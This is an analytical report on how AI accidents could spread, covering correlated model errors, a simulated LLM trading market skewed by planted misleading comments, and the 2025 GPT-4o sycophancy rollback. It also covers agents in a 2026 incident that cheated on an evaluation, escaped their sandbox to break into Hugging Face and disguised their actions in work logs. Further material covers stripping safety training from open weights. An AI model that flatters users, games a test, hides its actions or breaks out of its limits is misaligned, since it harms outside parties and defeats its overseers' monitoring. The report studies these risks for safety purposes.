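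Nobody knows exactly why models fail in the same way. Developers train them on much of the same text, some of which now comes from other models. One theory is that as models improve, they converge on the same internal picture of the world, which would explain why accuracy matters so much. Some researchers have recently challenged this theory. Another possibility is that developers train models to produce answers people like, and people everywhere like similar answers.

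Shared mistakes are a particular problem when developers use one model to mark another's work, a cheap and common way of testing. If both choose the same wrong answer, the marking model accepts it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that marking models consistently overrated weaker models, especially ones from the same company. Agreement between AI models can therefore be weak evidence that an answer is right. Similarly, in the false alarm of 1979, the American command centres agreed because they were all looking at the same false data.

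### Why adding more judges stops helping

People often average many opinions in the hope that individual errors will cancel out. Suppose N judges estimate the same quantity, and each judge's error has a variance (the average squared error) of s². If the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the variance of the average is

s² × [r + (1 − r)/N]

Adding judges shrinks only the second term in the brackets. The table gives the variance as a multiple of s², and the last column shows how many independent judges would be as good as the correlated ones.

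| Judges | Independent errors (r = 0) | Correlated errors (r = 0.3) | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **10** | 0.1 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| **100** | 0.01 | 0.307 | 3.3 |
| **1,000** | 0.001 | 0.3007 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.3, a thousand judges are therefore hardly better than ten. At 0.65, the figure from the CV test, a thousand models would be equivalent to about one and a half independent models. The 60% agreement on HELM is not a correlation in this sense, so it cannot be used in the formula.

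This is the formula for the million devices with a shared fault, written for an average instead of a total. The correlation that raised the number of devices failing on the worst days also limits how much a committee, a market or a group of AI agents can correct its members' mistakes.

### An experiment with simulated markets

In a market, errors can compound, because each trade changes the price that everyone else sees. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied this with AI agents that traded shares.

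They began by measuring how similarly the models behaved. Seven models each responded five times to 64 market situations. The researchers removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the share's price and its true value, which left, among other things, reactions to recent trends or to analysts' opinions. They then calculated the correlation between these remaining parts for each of the 21 pairs of models. The correlation was higher when the models scored better on general tests of ability, but coming from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of nearly 0.5, so averaging any number of such models would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging two independent ones.

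Next they built a market with a single share and ran it for 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were AI agents, all of them using the same model, and the rest bought and sold at random. The agents saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. After each round the price moved according to

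new price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / N

where N is the number of traders and δ sets how strongly trading moves the price. The researchers measured the tracking error, which is the average distance between the price and the true value.

When the agents had honest information, the tracking error fell steadily as they replaced the random traders. It was between 1.3 and 2.1, depending on the model, when every trader was an agent. Acting alike helped the market because the agents were right about the true value.

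The researchers then gave every agent eight comments each round, all saying that the estimate of the share's value was 25 to 30% too high and that the agents should trade on a lower one. An agent that followed them would value a share worth 120 at less than 100, and would sell when it should buy. With only AI agents in the market, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The agents' orders moved the price in the right direction 68% of the time for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. All three did so every time when the comments were mixed and neutral.

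Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not remove the main cause of the danger. Their reasoning about information is convincing, since traders who all read the same false report can make the same mistake however different they are. Their evidence about companies is weaker. They list eight models, two from each of four companies, so a group of seven contains only three pairs from the same company. Three pairs are too few to detect an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found with hundreds of models. They also never ran a market in which agents using different models traded with each other.

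The market was also much simpler than a real one, with one stock, no human investors and no exchange that could suspend trading, as the American futures exchange did for five seconds during the Flash Crash. The comments were unanimous and never stopped, which gave the agents little reason to doubt them. Random traders are an odd comparison too, because they don't read news and so can't be misled by it, as real investors can. The experiment is good evidence that the same agents can steady or destabilise a market depending on what they are told, but not of how likely they are to destabilise a real one.

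### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real fault of this kind reached ChatGPT's users in 2025. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model, on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

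OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentions that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Probably somewhat fewer people used the faulty version, because it was available for only a few days and some people chose other models.

The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked like an improvement. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People tend to reward answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new score weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

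Before OpenAI released the update, its automatic tests gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. A small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to trust them over the experts.

This staged release failed for a different reason from those that can let a software fault through. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have crashed the first few computers in any trial. In OpenAI's trial, the fault was probably visible from the start, but the company was measuring whether people liked the answers, so the fault looked like success. A small trial can also miss rare harm, as it can miss rare software faults. If flattery seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 people would probably include none of those harmed, while 500 million users would include about 5,000.

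Users noticed the problem within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports, some of them about the chatbot supporting delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that something was wrong, and late that night the company reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got it first and paying users later on Tuesday 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

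The fault therefore lasted about five days from first appearance to full withdrawal. It affected people worldwide, but most probably got nothing worse than irritating praise. Nobody knows how many were harmed. Those most at risk relied on the chatbot during a mental health crisis or before an important decision, and they may also have been the least likely to complain that it was agreeing with them.

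### The case for sharing a model

The same episode shows an advantage of having one supplier. OpenAI could change the model for everyone from its own computers, whereas after the CrowdStrike failure technicians had to visit machines one at a time. Having many users also makes a fault easier to notice. If a hundred companies had each made the same mistake with their own chatbots, each would have had to find and fix it separately.

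A supplier can correct a faulty model or restore an earlier version only while it controls the copies. Some companies let anyone download their models, and they cannot withdraw copies that other people are running. Restoring an earlier version also helps only if that version lacks the fault, and a defect that has been present for years may be in every available version. Correcting the model also does not undo what people have already done on its advice.

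The other argument for sharing is that variety helps little if the alternatives are worse. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. The firms were most successful at hiring the best applicants when each used one of the newest models, even though the mistakes of these models were more alike than those of a random selection. They did worst when all of them used the same randomly chosen model. This evidence suggests that having several suppliers is best if all their models are good, but that a firm should not choose a poor model just to be different.

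The results for applicants were mixed. In one version, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms had chosen independently, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the figure was about 20%, though some of those people may have been unsuitable. In another version, where each firm hired one person, the applicants who found work were happiest with their employers when all the firms used a single model, because the favourites received several offers and could choose between them.

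Correlation also weakens the usual reason for wanting a second opinion. Suppose one excellent model is wrong in 1% of cases, while two lesser models from different companies are each wrong in 3%. If the lesser models make their mistakes independently, both are wrong only 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.09% of the time, so someone who consults both is much more likely to get at least one correct answer. With a correlation of r between their mistakes, the chance that both are wrong is

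p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that either one is. For p = 0.03 and r = 0.3, this comes to 0.96%, practically the same as relying on the excellent model alone. Variety is valuable when it brings independent mistakes, and a different company's name on the product does not guarantee that.

### Where a shared error would be severe

Most shared errors will be harmless, because people ignore a bad restaurant tip or correct a clumsy letter. The danger is greater if people or machines act on the answer before anyone checks it against independent evidence, and if they cannot undo the result.

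Hacker and colleagues name hiring, lending and online content moderation as uses in which a biased model could distort decisions everywhere. Being turned down for a loan by every bank, rather than just one, can keep someone from buying a home or starting a business. The fault is also hard for any one bank to see, because it knows only about its own refusal. So few people may be affected that the overall statistics look normal.

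Medical mistakes can be irreversible, and a second opinion offers little protection if both doctors consult the same model. In financial markets, traders who have never met can push the same price in the same direction, so a shared error could hurt even people who don't use AI, such as pensioners whose funds own the shares.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that AI agents built on similar models may all fail on the same input, and that agents meant to check each other's work may instead adopt each other's mistakes. If a company asks five such agents to review a payment, five approvals might provide little more evidence than one.

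A simple way to limit the damage is to have a person confirm an action before it happens. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) applies Perrow's theory to AI and recommends this step because it loosens the coupling between a model and whatever it controls. The paper mentions a 2017 case in which Facebook's translation software turned a man's "good morning" into "attack them", and police arrested him. The software had users all over the world, but the arrest was a local accident, and an officer who could read the original Arabic would have prevented it. Confirmation protects people only if whoever gives it has the time and knowledge to disagree. Someone who has to approve hundreds of actions a day and has seen the model get nearly all of them right will probably start approving them without looking.

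## AI agents and the dispute over a worldwide AI accident, 2026

An AI agent can act without waiting for a person, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does harm only if someone follows it. In July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI attacked another company for days before anyone at OpenAI knew.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its newest models could break into computer systems. The agents should have had no access to the internet and no contact with each other. Instead, they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for users worldwide. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat on the test and obtained information that helped them do so.

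METR, an institute that evaluates AI models, later investigated the scale of the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports METR's findings that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

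| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **26 May** | An agent gets online without permission |
| **4 to 5 July** | Agents overload an internal service, and security staff investigate |
| **8 July** | OpenAI restores the service, and agents get online again |
| **10 to 13 July** | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible |
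| **19 July** | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents |
| **20 to 21 July** | OpenAI connects them to Hugging Face and says so publicly |

OpenAI took 54 days from the first unauthorised connection to find out what was happening. One of its teams had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the managers who dealt with the July overload did not know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts the May activity among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The operators at Chernobyl also had no explanation of an earlier accident that could have warned them.

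The damage was small. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, such as passwords and access keys. It had found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later added that the agents had collected credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions. According to Quartz (2026), they also got into four accounts, each on a different service. One belonged to a customer of Modal, which rents out computing power.

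A wider review then found activity unrelated to Hugging Face. By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations and removed users' images from hosting sites, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Agents had also left about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers uncovered this activity, which OpenAI had not made public.

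*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that some agents had read public information on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to break into a Department of Education website. The department found no effect on the site or its databases.

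The agents' activity touched at least two continents, but it was not a global accident. It mostly created investigation and cleanup work, and nobody is known to have suffered serious harm. It could have reached much further, because people in many countries download models from Hugging Face and build products on them. If the agents had altered a popular model, the change could have spread through ordinary downloads, much as NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through a tax program.

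### Whether this is a sixth route

The incident combined several of the five routes by which a local failure can become global. One was a shared fault, since many of the agents were copies of the same model and had the same tendency to cheat. Another was a cascade, in which each discovery that one agent passed to others led to further break-ins. The agents also travelled over an existing network.

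But in the five routes, the path of the harm depends on conditions that existed before the accident. Fallout follows the wind, and a computer worm uses the methods its author gave it. The agents instead searched for a path during the accident. When OpenAI closed their way onto the internet in early July, they found another on the day the service came back. It is therefore reasonable to speak of a sixth route, in which software pursuing a task looks for its own way around obstacles. People have always done this in deliberate attacks, but it is new in an accident. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew that no person had ordered it.

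Engineers usually judge a barrier by how often it fails, and searching agents make that number misleading. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way past a barrier. If they work separately and their chances are independent, an average of 0.7 agents will get through. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999^700 ≈ 50%

If any agent that gets through tells all the others how, the average number who can get past the barrier rises 500-fold, from 0.7 to about 350, even though the barrier itself is no weaker. In practice, copies of one model would often try the same things, so the chance that any of them succeeds would be lower. Some would also refuse to go through. OpenAI found agents that saw what the others were doing, judged it unethical and took no part.

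### Warning shot or badly built test

OpenAI called the incident "a 'warning shot' for us and for the world". Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, told Booth that if developers could not contain a model this capable, they should worry about much more powerful ones. An unnamed OpenAI employee said that similar, smaller incidents had been happening inside the company for some time. Anthropic also disclosed an incident in April, in which a model running inside the company gained unauthorised access. A researcher found out when the model emailed him while he was having lunch in a park.

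Others thought the software had simply done its job. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." The computer scientist Cal Newport was also unsurprised, saying that OpenAI had built a system to break into computers, removed the usual restrictions and let it run without supervision. He blamed the company's carelessness and cited a Financial Times report that some OpenAI staff had expected something like this.

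The evidence for carelessness is strong. OpenAI had software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. It found that the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The test included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up. The instructions and controls of the ordinary ChatGPT product could reduce the tendency to attack the surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit nuclear plants, pointed out that plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, which OpenAI had not done.

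Woodward's description fits the later evidence less well. When they were attacking Hugging Face, most of the agents had already obtained the answers to their tasks by cheating. They carried on because they expected the scoring program to check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Several agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably beyond their task, but continued. Hobbhahn's use of "rogue" seems fair, since he means behaviour far outside what the developer intended and makes no claim about malice.

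Newport wrote before METR published its findings, and he described a single program that came up with one odd plan. Several hundred agents dividing up the work is harder to dismiss as a quirk. But the disagreement matters less than it seems, since a badly planned test caused the Chernobyl accident and people still had good reason to worry about the reactor. Carelessness is also likely to recur if companies are racing. In NYU's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos argues that competition gives each company little reason to impose safety controls unless the others do too.

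Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, considered the test itself normal and said the industry had run similar ones for years. He thought the models had since become capable enough for a failed test to damage real systems. If he was right, precautions that were adequate in 2024 had become inadequate even though no one had relaxed them.

### Russell and Hinton on a disaster like Chernobyl

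Two of the best-known AI researchers warn of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or worse. Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, has said that the head of a leading AI company privately described such a disaster to him as the better of two possible futures, because it might frighten governments into regulating AI. In the other, governments would do nothing until people lost control of AI altogether.

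Russell himself argues that nobody can write down everything people care about as a goal for a machine. A very capable machine with an incomplete goal may do great damage while achieving it. It also has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. The July incident is good evidence for the first part of this argument, since the agents pursued a high score at the expense of a company that had nothing to do with the test, but it is much weaker evidence for the part about being switched off.

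Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, estimated that year that AI had a 10 to 20% chance of causing human extinction within thirty years. The figure is his personal judgement, and no calculation supports it. He points out that few examples exist of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He also emphasises that when one copy of a model learns something, every other copy can have the same knowledge almost immediately, while people have to teach each other slowly.

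"On the scale of Chernobyl" can also refer to either reach or severity. The CrowdStrike failure matched Chernobyl in reach, stopping work on several continents, but no software failure has been as severe. For an AI accident to be that severe, agents or faulty models would probably have to affect something that lives depend on, such as a power grid or a hospital, or help someone make a weapon.

### How well the comparison holds

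| | Chernobyl | An accident with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical limits** | A fixed amount of fuel, and fallout that thins with distance | Needs specialised computers, but distance hardly matters |
| **Copying** | None | Possible if agents obtain the model's files and somewhere to run them |
| **Speed** | Explosion within seconds, release over ten days | Six days in July 2026, possibly much less |
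| **Reversibility** | Some land unusable for decades | Software is easy to restore, but deaths and leaked data are permanent |
| **Opposition** | None | Agents may get around repairs or hide what they do |

Physical limits are the most reassuring difference for nuclear power, because every reactor holds a known amount of radioactive material. An AI agent also depends on physical things, but they limit it in another way. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fills about one terabyte if each parameter takes up one byte. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying it takes

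8 × 10¹² bits / 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. Running the copy is much harder, since it takes a group of specialised chips that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Agents that escaped would have to rent or steal time on such machines, and the owners would have a good chance of noticing. In July the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could stop them by ending the tests.

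This protection will weaken. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to match these capabilities soon. More organisations will then run capable agents, and some will have weaker security than OpenAI.

Nobody at Chernobyl could have done anything useful in the seconds between the first alarms and the explosion. The attack on Hugging Face took days, which would have been plenty of time to respond if someone at OpenAI had been watching. Agents work around the clock and will become faster, so OpenAI now wants monitoring systems that will eventually be able to shut down a serious incident without waiting for a person.

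Whether the damage from an AI accident can be reversed depends almost entirely on what the agents can affect. A company can replace its passwords and restore its files within days, whereas caesium from Chernobyl will contaminate parts of Ukraine and Belarus for generations. But data that agents have posted publicly may stay in other people's hands, and an agent that controls machinery could do physical damage that no backup can repair.

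The comparison with Chernobyl is too optimistic in one respect, because AI agents could work against efforts to control them. Nuclear safety measures, such as thick walls and backup pumps, rely on the hazard not changing in response to them. In July, some agents experimented with disguising their actions in the records of their work. They seem to have been trying to fool the automatic scoring program, but people use the same records to find out what went wrong. There is no sign that these agents had a long-term plan to deceive their developers, but an agent that kept up such a plan could make a dangerous system look safe.

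### Wooldridge and the Hindenburg

Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, fears a smaller disaster that would end public trust in AI. In February 2026 he compared it to the Hindenburg, a German airship filled with hydrogen that caught fire while landing in New Jersey on 6 May 1937. The fire killed 36 people, and passenger airship travel never recovered. Wooldridge thinks companies are under enormous commercial pressure to release AI products before testing them properly. He suggested the disaster might be a deadly software update for self-driving cars, an AI-assisted hack that grounds the world's airlines, or an AI mistake that bankrupts a major company.

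The update could kill people on several continents if many cars shared the fault, while a bankruptcy might start as a local accident. But even a local accident could damage trust far away, as the Fukushima accident did in Germany, which then closed reactors.

The Hindenburg is a doubtful guide to what would happen next. The crash of the American airship Akron in 1933 had killed more people, 73. Newsreels of the Hindenburg fire had a huge effect on the public, but passengers also had an alternative in aeroplanes, which were improving quickly. An American airline began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. Cars kill far more people than airships did, but hardly anyone proposes giving them up, because most drivers have no good substitute.

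AI has more in common with cars in this respect. It comes in many products, which people use for very different purposes. If an AI system crashed a fleet of lorries, people might ban driverless lorries and go on using AI to write letters. Wooldridge's warning is most convincing for uses of AI that people can easily do without or already have little confidence in.

### Many small harms

Russell and Wooldridge both have in mind a single, sudden event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls sudden catastrophes "decisive" and contrasts them with "accumulative" ones, in which AI gradually weakens a society's ability to cope with trouble. Fake images and automated persuasion make it harder to agree on facts, cyberattacks become more common, and many people lose their jobs or their trust in government. Eventually an event that a healthier society would have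 survived, such as a long power cut, causes a collapse. This can happen without any AI system seizing control or being especially intelligent.

Adam Bales, also a philosopher, describes a related danger he calls a polycrisis, in which AI brings several serious problems at about the same time and each makes the others harder to deal with.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. The average number of unresolved crises at any moment is the number that begin each year multiplied by the time each one takes to resolve, in years:

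N = crises per year × duration

If six crises begin each year and each takes three months to resolve, the average number in progress at once is N = 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. If they begin independently, five or more will be in progress about 2% of the time. Suppose AI doubles the number of crises to twelve a year, and each takes six months to resolve because the same officials and engineers have to deal with all of them. N then rises to 12 × 0.5 = 6, and five or more are in progress about 71% of the time.

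One objection is that small harms give people time to learn, as boiler explosions did. Kasirzadeh would have to reply that AI damages the courts, newspapers, universities and public agencies that would do the learning. This is plausible for some harms, such as false news, which is hard to correct if people distrust everyone who corrects it. But it does not apply to every harm. A rise in cyberattacks gives companies a strong reason to improve their security, and AI can help them do it.

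The accumulative argument is also hard to test. Almost any bad news about AI fits it, and nobody knows how much damage a society can absorb before it collapses. The argument would be easier to judge if its supporters named measurements they expect to get worse each year, such as how long hospitals or power companies take to recover from an attack.

### Whether institutions limit the damage

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to transform society, but more slowly than its abilities improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that its effects will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. Before letting a better model perform surgery, for example, a hospital has to buy equipment, retrain its staff and satisfy its regulators and insurers. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but do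 not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

History gives this argument some support. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. If AI enters dangerous industries at a similar pace, people will have many small accidents to learn from before AI controls anything that could kill thousands.

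The July incident is a problem for this view. OpenAI had never released the internal model that caused most of the damage, so no organisation had adopted it. The agents reached Hugging Face over an existing internet connection, so the slow pace of adoption protected nobody. Slow adoption limits the harm from AI that people choose to put in charge of something, but it does much less to limit the harm from agents that break in from outside.

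Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. Breaking into a computer has a checkable result, because an attempt either works or fails. Agents may therefore become dangerous in this area long before they can run a hospital. However, the incident's outcome supports the emphasis on resilience. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and used AI of its own to analyse it. This is probably the strongest evidence so far that a well-prepared victim can contain the harm even if the developer has failed.

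Resilience also appeals to people who disagree about the main danger. Those who fear a gradual collapse and those who worry most about a badly tested update both want hospitals and power grids to recover faster. Resilience helps least in the extreme cases that worry Hinton, in which nobody would be able to recover.

### Whether a smaller disaster would come first

Many people hope that a limited accident will frighten governments into acting before a catastrophe. In the model that Shovelain and Turchin discuss, a smaller catastrophe comes before a larger one between two thirds and three quarters of the time. To prevent the larger one, the smaller one would also have to lead to rules that work. If half of the smaller catastrophes did so, a warning would prevent the larger one only a little over a third of the time, and people would still have died in the smaller one.

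Past accidents have only sometimes led governments to act. The Brockton explosion led to boiler rules, and the thalidomide injuries led to stricter American drug laws, but the refinery deaths of 1924 only briefly interrupted sales of leaded petrol. Outsiders learned almost nothing from the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk for more than a decade, because Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Governments seem to act when an accident is visible, its cause is clear and the remedy is obvious.

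The July incident was visible but killed nobody. In response, OpenAI paused part of its training, and two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *AI #179 Part 2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Lieu citing the incident as an example of the problem the bill was meant to address. Introducing a bill is easy, however, and most never become law.

OpenAI also had no legal duty to tell the public. According to Booth, laws in California and New York require large AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version the legislature passed would have covered the July incident, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others had weakened the law. The British boiler explosions of the 1860s killed fewer than two people each on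 average, so engineers would have had very little to learn from if they had heard only about explosions that threatened 50 lives.

The next warning may not be as clear. The public learned of the July attack because the agents left plenty of evidence, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI chose to admit its part. The agents did little to avoid human investigators. More capable agents might hide their activity inside the company that runs them and interfere with its monitoring, so the first accident that outsiders notice could be much larger.

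## Measures to keep AI accidents local, 2024 to 2026

If the first accident outsiders notice may already be large, it helps to limit how far any accident can spread before people understand it. Developers, their customers, insurers and governments each have some control over how far it spreads.

| Measure | What it can block | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staged release** | A shared fault in a new model | Most users wait longer | Harm that appears slowly |
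| **Withdrawal** | A shared fault already in use | Products built on the model may break | Copies the supplier doesn't control |
| **Several models** | A fault in one model or supplier | Extra testing | Mistakes the models share |
| **Working without AI** | A cascade from a failed supplier | Staff, practice and slack | Wrong answers nobody notices |
| **Incident reports** | A repeat of a known failure | Embarrassment and lawsuits | The first failure of its kind |
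| **Mutual inspection** | Carelessness inside one company, including escaped agents | Rivals may see secrets | Developers who don't take part |
| **Insurance** | Careless use, through the price of cover | Premiums | Thousands of losses at once |

### Staged release and withdrawal

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in four sizes over nine months because it feared people would misuse it. It released the largest only after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller ones. Companies now more often give a finished model to outside testers and then to a growing share of users.

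Staging works only if the fault shows up before the release is complete. If the first group is a share s of all users, the company doubles the group every T days, and people notice the fault after d days, then

share exposed = s × 2^(d/T)

until it reaches everyone. Starting with 1% and doubling daily, a fault that people notice after three days reaches 8% of users, and one that takes a week reaches all of them. Doubling weekly would cut that last figure to 2%, but the full release would take almost seven weeks, which is a long time to hold back a product when competitors are releasing theirs. OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 had reached all its users before the company saw that something was wrong.

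Bengio and colleagues report that laboratory tests are becoming less reliable because models more often recognise that they are being tested. A small release to real customers avoids this problem because there is no test to recognise. But staged release offers no protection against a model that only its developer is using, as in the July attack on Hugging Face.

The American government also reviews some of the most advanced models under a voluntary framework that accompanies an executive order of 2 June 2026. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish the framework. Until he does, outsiders can't judge which faults the review is likely to catch.

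If a fault gets through, the supplier can withdraw the model and restore an earlier one, as OpenAI did in 2025. Users may object to losing a model even when its replacement does better on most tests. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users complained that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. A business that has built a product on a model has more to lose, because the replacement may respond differently to the same instructions. Suppliers therefore have a reason to hesitate to withdraw a model, particularly when the evidence of harm is unclear.

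### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable computers can run it without the developer's involvement. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to take the copies down, but people had already downloaded the weights and kept sharing them.

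The publisher of a faulty model can release a corrected version, but can't make anyone install it. NotPetya infected unpatched computers even though Microsoft could deliver its patches automatically. Most people who download a model don't get automatic updates from its publisher.

Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish undid most of the safety training in Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A later method, called abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the model's weights to remove it.

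Many companies still want developers to publish more model weights. On 24 July 2026, 25 organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, called for wider use of models that institutions can download and modify. More than 270 had signed by 3 August, according to *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026). Publishing weights can help keep some accidents local. A hospital that runs its own copy can carry on when the supplier's service fails, and one faulty update cannot change every copy at once. However, the developer cannot remove mistakes from copies that users have already downloaded.

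As a compromise, a developer could offer a model only through its own service for several months before publishing the weights. This would expose faults that appear in ordinary use during that time, but the developer would have to test separately to find out what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

### Second models and manual fallbacks

A second AI supplier is useful when the first has an outage or withdraws its model. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and other financial firms to plan for the loss of technology suppliers they depend on. A second supplier's model is much less useful for catching wrong answers, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

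A simple check of a different type can catch more of a model's mistakes than a second model does. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose in 1% of cases, and a second model repeats 60% of those mistakes. Both models then recommend a dangerous dose in 0.6% of cases. A program that compares each dose with a table of safe maximums might catch 70% of the first model's mistakes, which leaves 0.3%. The program contains far less medical knowledge than the second model, but its errors have different causes from the first model's. Such a check helps only where someone can write down a simple limit, which is easy for doses and hard for legal advice.

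The ability to work without AI protects against cascades and long outages. When ransomware disabled computers at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro in March 2019, workers ran plants by hand from printed instructions, and retired employees came back to help. The attack cost the company about $70 million, but much of its production continued.

Norsk Hydro could do this because some people remembered the old methods. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22% a few months afterward. This doesn't prove that AI eroded their skill, since their workload and patients may also have changed, but it is a reason for hospitals to keep doing some routine work without AI. Doing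 so costs money every year and gives up part of the benefit of AI. A manual fallback also helps only if people know when they need it. An outage makes the need obvious, but a wrong answer that sounds confident gives them no reason to switch.

### Incident reports

Reporting an accident can stop it from happening again. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the water level and cut back the emergency flow of cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Engineers at the manufacturer urged the company to warn its other customers, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island, which had the same make of reactor. Operators there made the same mistake eighteen months after the Davis-Besse accident.

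Pilots have had a better system since 1976. They can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them and shares the lessons without naming them. NASA has received over two million reports.

AI has nothing comparable that covers the whole industry. Fortune (2026) points out that nobody noticed two AI agent incidents disclosed that summer, one involving stolen data and the other planted malware, at the time they happened, and that there is no guarantee the next one will be disclosed. A company that reports an incident may also be sued or show attackers where its defences are weak.

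Even an honest report may not reach the people who need it. A hospital may buy a scheduling tool from one firm, which adapted a model from another and runs it on a third firm's computers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) finds that each firm in such a chain tends to keep its knowledge of risks to itself, probably for commercial reasons. Some dangers also arise only when the parts are combined, so no supplier knows about them beforehand. A useful reporting system would therefore have to include customers as well as the few companies that train the models.

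### How nuclear operators came to inspect each other

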